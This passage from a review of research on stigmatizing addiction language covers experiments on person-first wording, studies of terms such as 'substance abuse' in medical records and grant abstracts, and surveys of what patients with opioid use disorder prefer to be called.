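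Schiff and colleagues did find a difference on custody when they examined the individual statements after the main analysis. Among people who read about heroin, 38.9% of those who saw "addicted baby" thought the mother should lose custody, compared with 26.2% of those who saw "substance-exposed newborn". With 20 statements, chance alone could easily produce one such gap. A new experiment should test the custody question directly, because this phrase could do the most harm in child welfare decisions.

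The label may have had little effect because it described the baby, while the questions were about the mother. People also judged her harshly whichever phrase they read. More than 85% agreed that poor choices had caused her addiction and that she had put her baby in danger, although she had followed her treatment. Yet more than 80% also agreed that she had an illness and could be a good mother. Many people thus accepted that her addiction was an illness and still blamed her for getting it, which attribution theory in its simplest form does not predict.

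### Violent crime and physical disability

Some advocates recommend person-first language for every stigmatized group. Schumann and Zohny (2025) tested it on two very different groups in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data. Participants in the UK rated "violent criminals", "people who have committed a violent crime", "the physically disabled", "people with a physical disability" or, as a control, "most people". The researchers expected person-first wording to help both groups, but violent criminals less, because people's negative attitudes to crime would matter more to them and be harder to change.

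The opposite happened. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5 for the 403 people in the four groups other than the control.

| Rating | "Violent criminals" | "People who have committed a violent crime" | "The physically disabled" | "People with a physical disability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotypes | 3.88 | 3.49 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Negative feelings | 4.25 | 3.86 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
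| Unwillingness to have contact | 4.50 | 4.08 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| Positive stereotypes | 2.63 | 2.58 | 3.79 | 3.49 |
| Dehumanization | 3.50 | 3.40 | 2.21 | 2.38 |

For violent crime, person-first wording significantly improved the first three ratings and had no significant effect on the other two. For physical disability, it improved none of the ratings. It reduced positive stereotypes, meaning that people rated the group as less knowledgeable and open-minded, and it increased dehumanization. The dehumanization scale covered traits that people share with animals, such as being calm, curious or inflexible, so a higher score does not mean that participants thought of disabled people as less than human in any obvious sense. The dehumanization result is also weaker, because its p-value of 0.029 misses the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Schumann and Zohny had planned their sample around to account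 for testing five outcomes. The fall in positive stereotypes (p = 0.005) meets that threshold.

Many participants misremembered the phrase they had read. Of the 136 people who saw "people who have committed a violent crime", 47 later remembered it as "violent criminals". With disability the mistake was mostly the reverse, and 36 of the 138 people who saw "the physically disabled" remembered "people with a physical disability". As planned, the researchers excluded everyone who misremembered. This can bias a randomized experiment, because people who notice an unusual phrase may differ from those who don't. However, the results were largely the same in a bigger sample with fewer exclusions. The errors suggest that person-first language is already the usual way to talk about disability, at least among these participants, but is still unusual for crime.

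That difference might help explain the result. Schumann and Zohny consider the possibility that if "the physically disabled" sounds old-fashioned or insulting, readers may react by defending the group. They also point out that participants rated disabled people more favorably than "most people", which left little room for improvement. But this can only explain why ratings did not rise, not why some of them fell.

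Earlier research had also given uneven results. Schumann and Zohny cite a study by St. Louis that compared twelve pairs of terms and found that person-first language improved impressions for only two, "person with leprosy" instead of "leper" and "person with psychosis" instead of "psychotic". In another study, person-first language slightly reduced the perceived risk that violent offenders would commit another crime, but made no difference for people convicted of nonviolent property or drug offenses. Findings about people with mental illness or criminal records are therefore poor evidence of how person-first language affects attitudes toward people with OUD.

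For the same reason, the disability result does not refute the experiments on addiction. None of Schumann and Zohny's participants rated people with addiction, and "the physically disabled" is not an insult comparable to "junkie". Public attitudes to addiction, like those to violent crime, are already negative, which leaves more room for improvement. Schumann and Zohny suggest that person-first language may also work better for things people think can change, and drug use fits that description better than most physical disabilities. These are reasons to expect a benefit for OUD, but experiments on addiction are needed to confirm it.

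The favorable result for violent crime also calls for caution, because participants may have been kinder only because the person-first phrase described a milder case. "Violent criminals" suggests a habit or a type of person, whereas "people who have committed a violent crime" could describe someone who hit a stranger once, twenty years ago. Changing "addict" to "person with opioid use disorder" has a similar complication, since it replaces a vague word with a diagnosis.

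### Objections to changing the words

Some critics think person-first language can itself mark a condition as shameful. Gernsbacher, whose work Schumann and Zohny summarize, found that scholarly writers used it more often for children with disabilities than for children without them, and most often for the most stigmatized conditions. Readers could learn from this pattern to expect something bad after "person with". Tomlin and colleagues illustrate the objection by noting that people say "doctors", not "people who practise medicine".

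Gernsbacher's finding is about how writers use person-first language, and it could also be explained by guidance that recommends such language mainly for stigmatized groups. Writers would then use it more for those groups even if it had no effect on readers. Schumann and Zohny's disability result fits the objection, but their result for violent crime and Baker's for addiction go against it. The alternative to person-first language is also worse for OUD than for doctors, because "addict", unlike "doctor", is not a respected title. The objection does give writers a reason not to repeat "person with opioid use disorder" in every sentence. Once a note has recorded the diagnosis, "the patient" or "Ms. Smith" is shorter and doesn't draw attention to it.

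A new term may also take on the stigma of the old one, because people who dislike or fear a condition will eventually connect those feelings with whatever name it has. Ashford and colleagues warn that clinical terms can degrade into insults. Tomlin and colleagues make a similar point about replacing "schizophrenia", warning that any new name could acquire the same connotations without public education. There are already signs of this problem in both of Ashford's studies, where "person with a substance use disorder" had negative associations.

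The possibility that new terms will also become stigmatizing is a good argument against expecting a permanent solution from vocabulary. It is a weaker argument for keeping "addict", which had more negative associations than the person-first phrase when Ashford and colleagues compared them. Nobody has tracked the two terms over the years to see whether that difference is shrinking. Reasons based on accuracy also last longer than reasons based on tone. "Addicted baby" would still be false if "substance-exposed newborn" became an insult, and "physical dependence" would still describe something different from OUD.

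The psychologist Patrick Corrigan has raised the more practical concern that attention to words can replace changes that matter more. A hospital could remove "addict" from all its templates, announce that it had dealt with stigma, and still not offer buprenorphine to patients in withdrawal. Employers could adopt the approved phrase and keep rejecting applicants with a history of addiction. The campaign trial with health professionals gives this concern some support, since a clinician's story made participants much less likely to accept "addict" but did not significantly change any attitude toward patients.

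However, that trial did not show that learning about words made anyone do less to improve care, and none of the experiments on the public measured this either. Changing a template takes little effort, and the same hospital can also start prescribing. But in an hour-long training session, covering a list of forbidden words leaves less time to teach doctors how to start treatment. Tomlin and colleagues accept that new language does not necessarily prevent stigma, but still expect it to have a "small but important impact". The experiments support "small" better than "important", because they measured associations and opinions, and none followed people with OUD to see whether the wording affected their jobs, housing or treatment.

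## How often the terms appear in medical records

The experiments' relevance to patients depends partly on how often clinicians write words like "addict" and "abuser". In four studies of medical records, the figures range from 2.5% of notes to 81.1%. Most of this gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and whose records they searched, so neither figure is a general rate.

Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched hospital admission notes. Weiner, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, searched more than half a million notes of all kinds from Mass General Brigham, a New England health system. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes*, by William Bradford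 and colleagues, covers 221 stays at a university hospital in California. *Stigmatizing language in medical records of individuals electing medication for opioid use disorder* (2025) covers a network of treatment providers in Texas.

| Study | Words counted | Records searched | Share with stigmatizing language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | A list drawn from guidance on drug use, diabetes and pain | 48,651 admission notes for all inpatients at one medical center, 2018 | 2.5% of notes; 3.4% of the 6,197 notes for patients with SUD |
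| Weiner and colleagues | NIDA's list, with software that checked the context | 546,309 notes for 30,391 patients with a substance-related diagnosis, 2020–2021 | 18.4% of notes; 61.6% of patients |
| Bradford and colleagues | NIDA's list, checked by a doctor who read the notes | 221 hospital stays with an opioid-related diagnosis code, 2020 | 29% of stays |
| Texas study | NIDA's list, with software | 6,099 notes for 1,391 patients seeking medication for OUD, 2020–2021 | 81.1% of notes |

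### Why the counts differ

The 2.5% figure is low partly because Himmelstein and colleagues included everyone admitted to the hospital, even newborns, and most of those notes had no reason to mention drugs. But the figure was still only 3.4% for patients with a substance use disorder, and that number almost certainly leaves out most uses of "abuse". These patients' notes contained "substance abuse" 787 times and "abuse" in other phrases 3,478 times. Both terms are on the study's list, yet only 209 notes counted as stigmatizing. If every use had been counted, those notes would have averaged about 20 uses each. Himmelstein and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

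Weiner and colleagues did count "abuse" when it referred to drugs or alcohol. They found stigmatizing language in 59% of history-and-physical notes, which doctors usually write at admission, according to Recovery Research Institute's *An innovative method to track stigmatizing language in addiction treatment clinical notes*. The same health system's ethics board approved Himmelstein's study, so those notes probably came from there too. The rate there is unlikely to have risen from 3.4% to 59% in about three years, so most of the difference must come from how each study counted.

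Researchers have no standard list (lexicon) of stigmatizing terms to search for in medical records. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lexicons, which together contained 321 different terms. Only 45 terms appeared in at least two of them, and the only three that appeared in all four ("unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent") don't refer to drug use.

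Some lists are much broader than NIDA's. UNC School of Medicine's *Tip Sheet Language and OUD* (2023) also discourages "relapse" and "denies substance use". Doctors routinely write "denies" to record that a patient answered no, so counting it would flag many notes whose writers meant no disrespect. By contrast, Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) excluded all terms tied to a particular disease in *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*. They searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospitals for nine terms, such as "belligerent" and "unmotivated", and found them in 0.6% of the notes.

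Software that ignores context also makes mistakes, so Weiner and colleagues counted "alcoholic" in "the patient is an alcoholic" but not in "alcoholic hepatitis", and "abuse" in "drug abuse" but not in "emotional abuse". They still mistakenly counted the name Alcoholics Anonymous 635 times, which could account for at most 0.6% of the notes they flagged.

The choice between counting notes and counting patients matters more. The patients in Weiner's study had an average of 18 notes each. If every patient had exactly 18, and each note independently had an 18.4% chance of containing a listed term, the share of patients with at least one such note would be:

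1 − (1 − 0.184)¹⁸ ≈ 0.97

The actual share was 61.6%, because flagged notes were concentrated in some patients' records and some patients had few notes. But the calculation explains how a minority of notes can affect most patients. A longer period raises the share further. A team from Weill Cornell Medicine found at least one listed term in the records of 84.4% of 2,700 patients with OUD, according to epocrates' *APA 2024* (2024). Those records covered 2010 to 2023 and contained about 360 notes per patient, and a patient counted even if a term appeared only once.

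The Texas figure is the highest for individual notes, probably because all the patients were seeking medication for OUD. Clinicians had to refer to drug use in nearly every note, so one who habitually writes "abuse" would use the word far more often there than in notes about broken hips.

### Mostly "abuse"

Bradford and colleagues recorded 66 instances of stigmatizing language, and 63 of them were "abuse", mostly in the phrase "substance abuse". Two were "clean" or "dirty", and one was "intravenous drug user". A high count therefore does not mean that clinicians often write "addict" or "junkie". However, the study usually recorded only the first instance in each chart, so harsher words later in a chart could have gone uncounted.

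Larger studies also suggest that the harsher words are rare. In Himmelstein's 48,651 admission notes, "addict" appeared 13 times, "abuser" 22 times and "junkie" never. Weiner and colleagues found "junkie" 55 times, about once in every 10,000 notes, and the Recovery Research Institute points out that some of those may have been quotations from patients. In the Weill Cornell study, however, "addict" was among the most frequent terms. DSM-5's removal of "opioid abuse" does not obviously explain the use of "addict", although the study's records go back to 2010, before that change.

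The vignette experiments are an imperfect guide to how ordinary records affect readers. Kelly and Westerhoff tested "substance abuser", but clinicians far more often write "substance abuse", which names the behavior rather than labeling the person, and readers may react to it less strongly.

Clinicians do not always choose the stigmatizing terms in their notes. Hirshman, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and affirming provider language in medical records*, read 96 notes for 48 patients with OUD who had spent at least four weeks in Duke University Hospital. They found 434 instances of stigmatizing language, 34% of which came from drop-down menus and diagnosis codes. Some notes in Weiner's study apparently began with the ready-made heading "substance abuse evaluation".

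Training clinicians cannot remove terms that the software inserts. New York City's public hospitals are both training staff and changing the software. Gogia and colleagues report a pilot that replaces "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in common templates. The new term doesn't quite follow NIDA, which reserves "misuse" for prescription drugs.

### Which patients clinicians described this way

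Negative language is more common in the records of patients with substance use disorders, even when researchers exclude words about drugs. Gogia's nine terms appeared in the records of 15.3% of patients with a drug or alcohol use disorder, compared with 3.1% of all patients. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (Walker, Love and colleagues, 2025) studied intensive care notes written at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Patients with OUD had 2.8 times as many stigmatizing labels per chart as other patients, and 3.8 times as many "doubt markers", words such as "claims" and "insists" that cast doubt on a patient's account. Some of this difference may reflect how the patients behaved. For example, Walker's list includes "agitated", which can accurately describe someone in withdrawal.

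Among people who use drugs, poverty fairly consistently predicts stigmatizing language in medical records. In Weiner's study, 70% of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, had at least one flagged note, compared with 57% of those with commercial insurance. Bradford and colleagues found that homeless patients had 2.4 times the odds of stigmatizing language after adjusting for other characteristics. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) For patients who used other drugs besides opioids, the odds were 7.8 times as high. Doctors may use "substance abuse" as shorthand when a patient uses heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, so the phrase may reflect convenience as much as contempt.

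The results for race are less consistent. Himmelstein and colleagues found that notes about Black patients with a substance use disorder were 2.2 percentage points more likely to contain stigmatizing language than notes about White patients. Weiner and colleagues found such language in the records of 65% of Black patients and 63% of White patients, a difference that was not significant after adjustment for insurance, education and other factors. Himmelstein and colleagues had no data on income or education. Adjusting for these factors can statistically separate the effects of race and poverty, but it can also hide some of the effect of racism, because racism is one reason Black patients are more often poor.

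The studies also found conflicting sex differences. Men were more likely than women to have a flagged note in Weiner's study, but the Weill Cornell team found more stigmatizing language in notes about women, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Study* (2024).

Studies differ on which clinicians use such language most. In Weiner's study, it appeared in 4% of nurses' notes, 26% of physicians' notes and 47% of physician assistants' notes. Walker and colleagues found that nurses used stigmatizing labels 1.4 times as often as physicians. The studies' word lists probably explain much of the difference. Weiner's study used NIDA's list, which consists largely of names for drug use and the people who use drugs, and doctors write these when they record diagnoses. Walker's list also covers behavior, with words such as "combative", and nurses spend more time with patients.

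In Himmelstein's study, differences between clinicians explained almost none of the variation in stigmatizing language. Walker and colleagues found that such language clustered much more strongly by patient than by clinician. One likely reason is that clinicians often copy parts of earlier notes. An AI system that drafts a new note from old ones could repeat their wording too. A patient's first few notes may therefore influence for years how clinicians describe that patient.

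### Treatment, discharge and readmission

Several studies have compared outcomes for patients with and without stigmatizing language, such as "substance abuse," in their records. Bradford's raw figures show why these comparisons are hard to interpret, since the language was associated with both worse and better outcomes. Patients whose records contained it more often left the hospital against medical advice (17.2%, compared with 8.3% of the others). But doctors also started them on medication for OUD more often (17.2% compared with 5.7%), and fewer of them were back in the hospital within 30 days (10.9% compared with 25.5%).

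A better explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of patients. Homelessness is one likely confounder, meaning a factor that affects both the wording and the outcome. Among the 202 stays with housing data, stigmatizing language appeared in 56% of those by homeless patients and 21% of the others. Suppose that 20% of homeless patients leave early, perhaps to avoid losing a shelter bed, and that 5% of other patients do, whatever their notes say. With the numbers of patients in Bradford's study, the share leaving early would be:

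- with stigmatizing language: (32 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.05) / 62 ≈ 12.7%
- without it: (25 × 0.20 + 115 × 0.05) / 140 ≈ 7.7%

The language would appear to raise early departures by five percentage points even though it had no effect. In the real data, the odds of stigmatizing language were 2.3 times as high for patients who left against medical advice as for those who did not. After adjustment for homelessness, use of other drugs and the other factors, the ratio fell to 1.09. The study was so small that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 3.48, so it does not rule out a harmful effect.

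*Stigmatizing Language Detection in Opioid Use Disorder Patient-Directed Discharge Clinical Documentation* used a language model to search the records of 477 hospital admissions of patients with opioid use disorder. It found stigmatizing language in 84.1% of records for patients who left early and 62.2% of records for the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, race, insurance and marital status, the odds of such language were still 2.2 times as high for patients who left early. The analysis did not adjust for homelessness, which could explain part of the remaining difference.

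Critical notes may also be a result of a patient's decision to leave rather than a cause of it. A doctor who writes that a patient foolishly insisted on leaving, for example, is reacting to the departure, so that sentence cannot have caused it. *Stigmatizing language patterns in self directed discharges* examined the notes written around 165 such departures and found disapproval of the patient's reasoning or decisions in 64.8% of charts.

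Prescribing is less open to this problem, and the evidence of harm there is weaker. In *Using natural language processing to detect stigmatizing provider language*, a dissertation on intensive care records, Walker (2024) found that patients whose notes contained stigmatizing language left early more often, but found no significant association between such language and opioid painkiller prescriptions. By contrast, residents in Goddu's experiment chose less intensive pain treatment for Mr. R after reading a hostile note.

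Some research links better wording to better care. Bradford and colleagues cite a study of patients hospitalized with infections related to opioid use, in which those whose records used recommended terms were more likely to have a documented plan for continuing addiction treatment. The clinician's training may explain this link, because a doctor trained in addiction medicine is more likely both to write "opioid use disorder" and to arrange follow-up. If so, changing the wording alone would not lead to more follow-up. The survey that Rastegar summarizes fits this explanation, since clinicians who could consult an addiction service had lower stigma scores.

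Whether patients stay in treatment matters just as much. The Texas study covered people as they sought medication but did not examine how wording relates to their treatment outcomes. Hospitals that are rewriting their templates could test cause and effect more directly by changing the wording in randomly chosen wards first, then comparing how many patients in those wards and in the others received medication and stayed until discharge.

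### Research grants after official guidance

Finding out whether official advice changes what people write requires text from more than one year. *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance* (Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues, 2025) covers eleven years, though it examines grant abstracts rather than medical records. The researchers searched the abstracts of all 6,065 research grants that the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) began funding from fiscal year 2013 through 2023. They looked for nine terms that NIDA discourages, including "abuse", "addict" and "user", but did not count "abuse" in NIDA's own name.

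The share of abstracts with at least one of these terms fell from 53.8% in 2013 to 25.5% in 2023. "Abuse" was the most common term every year, followed by "user", and "junkie" never appeared. The fall was not steady:

| Period | What had happened | Average yearly change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | DSM-5 dropped "abuse" as a diagnosis in 2013 | −5% |
| 2017–2021 | The White House drug policy office issued guidance on wording in January 2017 | −11% |
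| 2021–2023 | NIDA issued its own guidance in 2021 | −4% (not significant) |

(These are relative changes, so a 5% fall from 50% would leave 47.5%.)

The decline was significantly faster after the 2017 guidance than before it, as one would expect if researchers had followed the advice. But there was no comparison group of researchers who had not received the guidance, and other influences, such as growing public attention to the opioid crisis, could have had the same effect. The decline did not speed up further after NIDA's 2021 guidance. Many of the researchers most willing to change may have done so by then, and two years of later data is too little to measure a small effect.

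Grant applicants also have a stronger reason than hospital doctors to follow NIDA's advice, because they are asking NIDA for money. They write their abstracts carefully because they expect reviewers to judge them, whereas a doctor may complete a note in minutes from a template that already contains "substance abuse". But a quarter of the abstracts still used a discouraged term in 2023.

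## What patients and people who use drugs say

Most patients with opioid use disorder (OUD) reject the word "junkie". They disagree about "addict", and many accept "substance abuse", a phrase that NIDA tells clinicians to avoid. Researchers have asked patients about these words in interviews and surveys. They have also asked whether stigma led people to hide their drug use or stay away from care, but they have seldom asked whether a particular word caused this.

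### Interviews in a Boston hospital

Sundaram and colleagues interviewed 11 patients and 23 clinicians at Tufts Medical Center for about half an hour each. The patients had used opioids, cocaine or methamphetamine within the past year. The clinicians included doctors, nurses, a case manager and a physical therapist.

Both groups objected to "junkie", but patients disagreed about "addict". One attended Narcotics Anonymous and refused to say "I'm an addict" even there, preferring "I'm in recovery". Another said, "I'm a user, I'm an addict, so what?" Some thought the word was at least better than "junkie", and some preferred "addicted to", which describes a state rather than a kind of person. Patients generally wanted plain language and suggested that staff use their names or say "person who uses drugs".

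Most of the clinicians agreed that words like "addict" were wrong. A rheumatologist said that many doctors now take more care over their notes because patients can read them. But an intensive care doctor still said "drug abuse", and complained of spending more time finding the right word than caring for the patient. Others thought person-first phrases were too long for medical notes, or dismissed them as political correctness. Several said that nobody had trained them to use such phrases.

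Patients talked about whether they would stay and be honest, while skeptical clinicians talked about their own decisions. One patient said that if staff didn't care, "I'll just walk out, and I'll go find somebody else". One clinician doubted that the wording would change how he or she managed patients. Both could be right, since a doctor may prescribe the same medication whatever the patient is called, and the patient may still leave before getting it.

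People in both groups thought clinicians' behavior mattered more than the words they used. One patient had never really heard doctors or nurses discuss drug use, but had noticed judgment in how they acted.

The study probably overstates agreement that words matter. It began recruiting clinicians through the hospital's opioid task force, whose members are likely to be more sympathetic than other staff. Interviewers also asked participants to comment on a published link between person-first language and better outcomes, which may have suggested the expected answer. Hospital doctors referred the patients, so the study could not include anyone who had stopped going to hospitals.

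### Surveys of preferred terms

*What's in a Name*, by Gazzola, Maclean and colleagues, surveyed 450 New England patients with OUD about a month after they started methadone treatment. Patients rated how much they wanted their counselors to use each term, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the share who agreed or disagreed with some of the terms for the patient. The rest were neutral.

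| Term for the patient | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Person with an addiction | 65.1% | 15.6% |
| Person with substance use disorder | 55.2% | 21.4% |
| Substance-dependent person | 54.3% | 23.2% |
| Addict | 53.1% | 26.4% |
| Person who uses drugs | 47.9% | 30.1% |
| Substance abuser | 45.7% | 33.0% |
| Drug abuser | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| Junkie | 11.6% | 74.0% |

Gazzola and colleagues conclude that patients' preferences generally match professional guidelines. This is true of the most popular term for people and of "junkie", but "addict" was rated almost as highly as "person with substance use disorder". The ratings for names of the condition fit the guidelines less well. "Addiction" was rated highest (75.1% agreed with its use), but "substance abuse" (71.6%) was rated above "substance use disorder" (63.8%). Each of the 14 names for the condition won majority approval, so many patients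 may not have felt strongly about any of them.

Health professionals have similar views. Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues found that 81.1% of the control group in the "Words Matter" trial thought "substance abuse" was appropriate in a clinical setting, and nearly half accepted "addict". The two surveys asked different questions, but patients and the professionals in the control group seem to agree with each other about these words more than either group agrees with NIDA.

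The patients preferred "client" (82.8% agreed) to any term that mentioned drugs or addiction. Many also liked "patient" (63.8%), but only about a quarter liked "customer".

For *In their own words* (2019), Pivovarova and Stein asked 263 people entering a hospital withdrawal program in Massachusetts to rate 12 labels from "I would never want to be called this" to "I would prefer to be called this". All had used heroin in the past month, and they could prefer several labels. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *How to refer to individuals with heroin use disorder*, the most preferred label was "person who uses drugs" (55.3%), followed by "person with a heroin addiction" (49.0%). "Heroin addict" was preferred by 41.6%, but 17.1% never wanted to be called that.

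"Person who uses drugs" was the favorite in this survey but did worse than "addict" among the methadone patients. One possible reason is that the phrase may no longer be true of them. People entering a withdrawal program have just been using heroin, whereas a patient a month into methadone treatment may have stopped.

Words based on "misuse" did poorly in both surveys. The largest share of people (23.7%) never wanted to be called a "heroin misuser", ahead of "heroin-dependent" (19.1%). Among the methadone patients, "substance misuse" was less popular than "substance abuse", although 60% accepted it. New York City's public hospitals are nevertheless testing "substance misuse" in their templates.

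That does not make the hospitals' choice a mistake, because patients can report which words they like but not how a word affects a doctor who reads it in their chart. A patient might not mind "substance abuser" and still receive worse care because of it. A term might also annoy a patient without affecting the doctor.

Neither survey included "person with opioid use disorder", the phrase guidance recommends most often for these patients. White patients in Gazzola's survey rated the nearest equivalent, "person with substance use disorder", higher than patients of other races did (an average of 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.26). All these results come from people already in treatment in one region of the United States, and Gazzola's survey included only English speakers.

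### Calling oneself an addict

More than 70% of the people in Pivovarova and Stein's survey called themselves addicts. They used the word most often at meetings of twelve-step mutual-support groups such as Narcotics Anonymous, where members customarily introduce themselves as addicts or alcoholics. Fewer than 15% called themselves "users" or used slang such as "junkie".

IRETA, an addiction training institute, warns professionals that calling oneself an addict is very different from hearing it from an outsider. This is good advice for talking to a stranger, but the distinction does not hold for everyone. About half of the methadone patients were content for a counselor to call them addicts, and those who favored twelve-step programs were more likely to be. For each extra point of agreement that such a program was the best treatment for them, the odds of giving "addict" a higher rating rose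 by a factor of 1.22. Between the two ends of the seven-point scale, that amounts to:

1.22⁶ ≈ 3.3

So patients who strongly agreed had about 3.3 times the odds of those who strongly disagreed.

People have good reasons for using the label. In *Recovery Dialects*, Ashford, Brown and colleagues mention the relief of saying the word aloud in a group and its part in building a new identity, which many researchers consider essential to recovery. At a meeting, everyone else has said the same thing, so the word expresses membership and honesty. It can also have a broader meaning there than in a hospital. One of the Boston patients complained that outsiders picture someone on a street known for drug use, when an addict "could be any one of us".

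The Recovery Research Institute suggests that some people call themselves addicts because they have accepted society's low opinion of them. It also points out that Pivovarova and Stein's participants had taken heroin only days earlier and may not yet have had another way to think of themselves.

Some drug-user organizations have adopted the insult "junkie" as a name. Around 1980, heroin users in the Netherlands formed campaign groups called *Junkiebonden*, or "junkie unions", which pressed for better access to methadone and clean needles. Taking an insult as a name can make it less shaming, and it makes clear that members are speaking for themselves rather than through doctors or relatives. But this was a political choice by activists, and few patients want staff to use the word. Recovery Research Institute notes earlier research in which people who took heroin found "junkie" shameful and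 associated it with less control over drug use than "user" or "addict".

It is still unclear whether calling oneself an addict does any harm. Ashford and colleagues surveyed 54 people in recovery from substance use disorders, recruited through private Facebook groups. About 35% regularly called themselves only "addict", 31% used both "addict" and "person with a substance use disorder", 26% used neither and 7% used only the person-first phrase. The four groups did not differ significantly in self-esteem, shame, self-stigma, well-being, length of recovery or "recovery capital" (the personal and social resources that help someone recover).

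The group that used only the person-first phrase had the longest average recovery, at 18 years, and the lowest self-stigma, but also the most shame. It had only four people, so these averages are almost no evidence about the phrase's effects. The survey's full sample was too small to rule out a real benefit or harm. It was also unusually successful, with an average of nearly 12 years in recovery, and would not have included people whom the label had discouraged from recovering. Gazzola and colleagues nevertheless cite this survey as linking the label "addict" to more stigma and worse recovery scores, without mentioning that the differences were not significant.

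Even a larger survey could not easily separate cause from effect, because people with low self-esteem may choose a harsh label. Researchers would have to follow people from their first meetings and compare the outcomes of those who adopted the label with those of similar people who did not.

The survey provides better evidence that people choose their words to suit the listener. Those who used both terms said "addict" mainly at twelve-step meetings and with friends, and used the person-first phrase most often when speaking in public. A patient who says "I'm an addict" may therefore be using language from those meetings, and a language model should consider that possibility when a user says the same thing.

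### From a label to missed treatment

Advice about wording is often based on the assumption that a patient who hears a label feels judged, then hides drug use or avoids care, and goes untreated. Studies have covered separate parts of this sequence, but none has followed the same patients through all of it.

One of the people Sundaram and colleagues interviewed said that "addict" made them feel ashamed and "like I'm nobody". This is direct evidence that the word hurts some patients, but 11 interviews are too few to show how common the reaction is. Clinicians can also make patients feel judged without using any label.

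For *Patient perceptions of and experiences with stigma using telehealth* (2024), Couch, Whitcomb and colleagues interviewed 30 patients in Oregon who had taken buprenorphine for OUD and had at least one phone or video appointment. Many said that guilt, shame or anxiety had made it difficult to seek care in person. Much of what they described had little to do with vocabulary. They dreaded waiting rooms where strangers seemed to stare, watched doctors' faces for disapproval and resented rules that made them feel like criminals. One waited four or five hours in withdrawal to see whether a bed would open up, and concluded, "this is how they treat drug addicts", though the staff may not have used the word.

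Telehealth helped some of these patients because they could no longer see the clinician judging them. One said, "Even if they are, it doesn't come across on the phone." It made things worse for others. One patient found it hard to win a clinician's trust over video, but the two respected each other as soon as they met in person. Another thought that doctors who got to know a patient face to face would "stop seeing you like an addict".

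There is more evidence that stigma leads people to conceal drug use or avoid care, but almost all of it is self-reported. For *Stigma from healthcare professionals and care-limiting behaviors*, Luderer, Stockreiter and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults with substance use disorders. According to the Addictions, Drug & Alcohol Institute's *What You Say Matters More Than You Think*, 49.6% had not told healthcare providers about their substance use, 36.1% had avoided medical care they needed and 30% had almost stopped a treatment. The institute attributes these figures to stigma, but people also hide drug use because they fear losing a job or custody of a child, and changing a doctor's vocabulary would not remove those risks.

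In *Are the self-stigma and perceived stigma of patients treated with methadone*, Pinhal, Schreck and colleagues (2024) asked patients in Nantes, France, about delays in seeking healthcare. Of the 72 who answered, 25% had delayed because they feared stigma over their methadone or buprenorphine. About a third said a professional had refused them care because of the medication.

In the Swedish interview study *Perceived healthcare stigma among patients in opioid substitution treatment*, some patients hid their methadone or buprenorphine treatment from other doctors. This can be dangerous, because doctors who don't know about the treatment can't check whether a new prescription is safe to combine with it. Other patients avoided ordinary clinics and relied on their addiction clinic for access to other health care.

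*Stigmatizing imagery for substance use disorders* cites a US national survey in which 22.7% of people who needed addiction treatment said stigma kept them out of it. The stigma may come from relatives or from the medication as much as from clinicians. A participant in *Perceived barriers to methadone maintenance treatment among Iranian opioid users* felt ashamed when family members reminded them to take their methadone, even though the family was being helpful and there was no offensive word to replace.

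Researchers who have compared stigma scores with actual treatment have not found the expected link. Pinhal and colleagues found almost no correlation between patients' self-stigma and the time they had taken to start medication after developing OUD (0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This was a poor test because it compared patients' self-stigma at the time of the survey with a delay that had often ended years earlier. Treatment could have reduced self-stigma in the people who had waited longest.

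Campbell, Riback and colleagues (2026), in *Does perceived stigma impact opioid use disorder treatment uptake*, studied 97 people with OUD at three New York City syringe service programs, which supply clean injecting equipment. All were in a trial of ways to start buprenorphine. At the start, they answered questions about discrimination, isolation and other people's low opinion of them, and the median participant reported 7 of 10 such experiences. After 30 days, 39 of the 97 had an active buprenorphine prescription, and their stigma scores did not differ significantly from those of the other 58.

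One result went in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. People who said that their drug use had once prevented them from getting medical care had 2.64 times the odds of having a prescription. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.05 to 6.66. It would be perverse to conclude that refusing care helps. As Campbell and colleagues suggest, people who seek care often also have more chances to meet a refusal. Suppose that each visit to a clinic carries a 5% risk of one. Someone who has made 2 visits has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal, and someone who has made 20 has a 64% chance:

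1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The second person is also more likely to turn up for buprenorphine, because that is another visit.

The study also does not show that stigma is harmless, because it missed anyone whom stigma had kept away from treatment entirely. Everyone in it had already come to a service for people who use drugs and said they wanted buprenorphine. Its questions also did not cover the words clinicians had used, so even a strong link between stigma and treatment would not have shown that changing "addict" to "person with opioid use disorder" would bring more people into treatment.

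### The missing trial

No study appears to have randomly assigned patients to different wording and measured whether they entered or stayed in treatment. The "Words Matter" trial randomized health professionals. A US trial listed in BiotechHunter's *Using AI and Peer Coaching to Address Racial Disparities* comes closer. It sends text messages to Black and Latino people who use opioids and measures whether they receive buprenorphine. But it combines messages about stigma with peer coaching, social services and help in finding care, so the researchers will not be able to attribute any increase in buprenorphine treatment to the choice of words.

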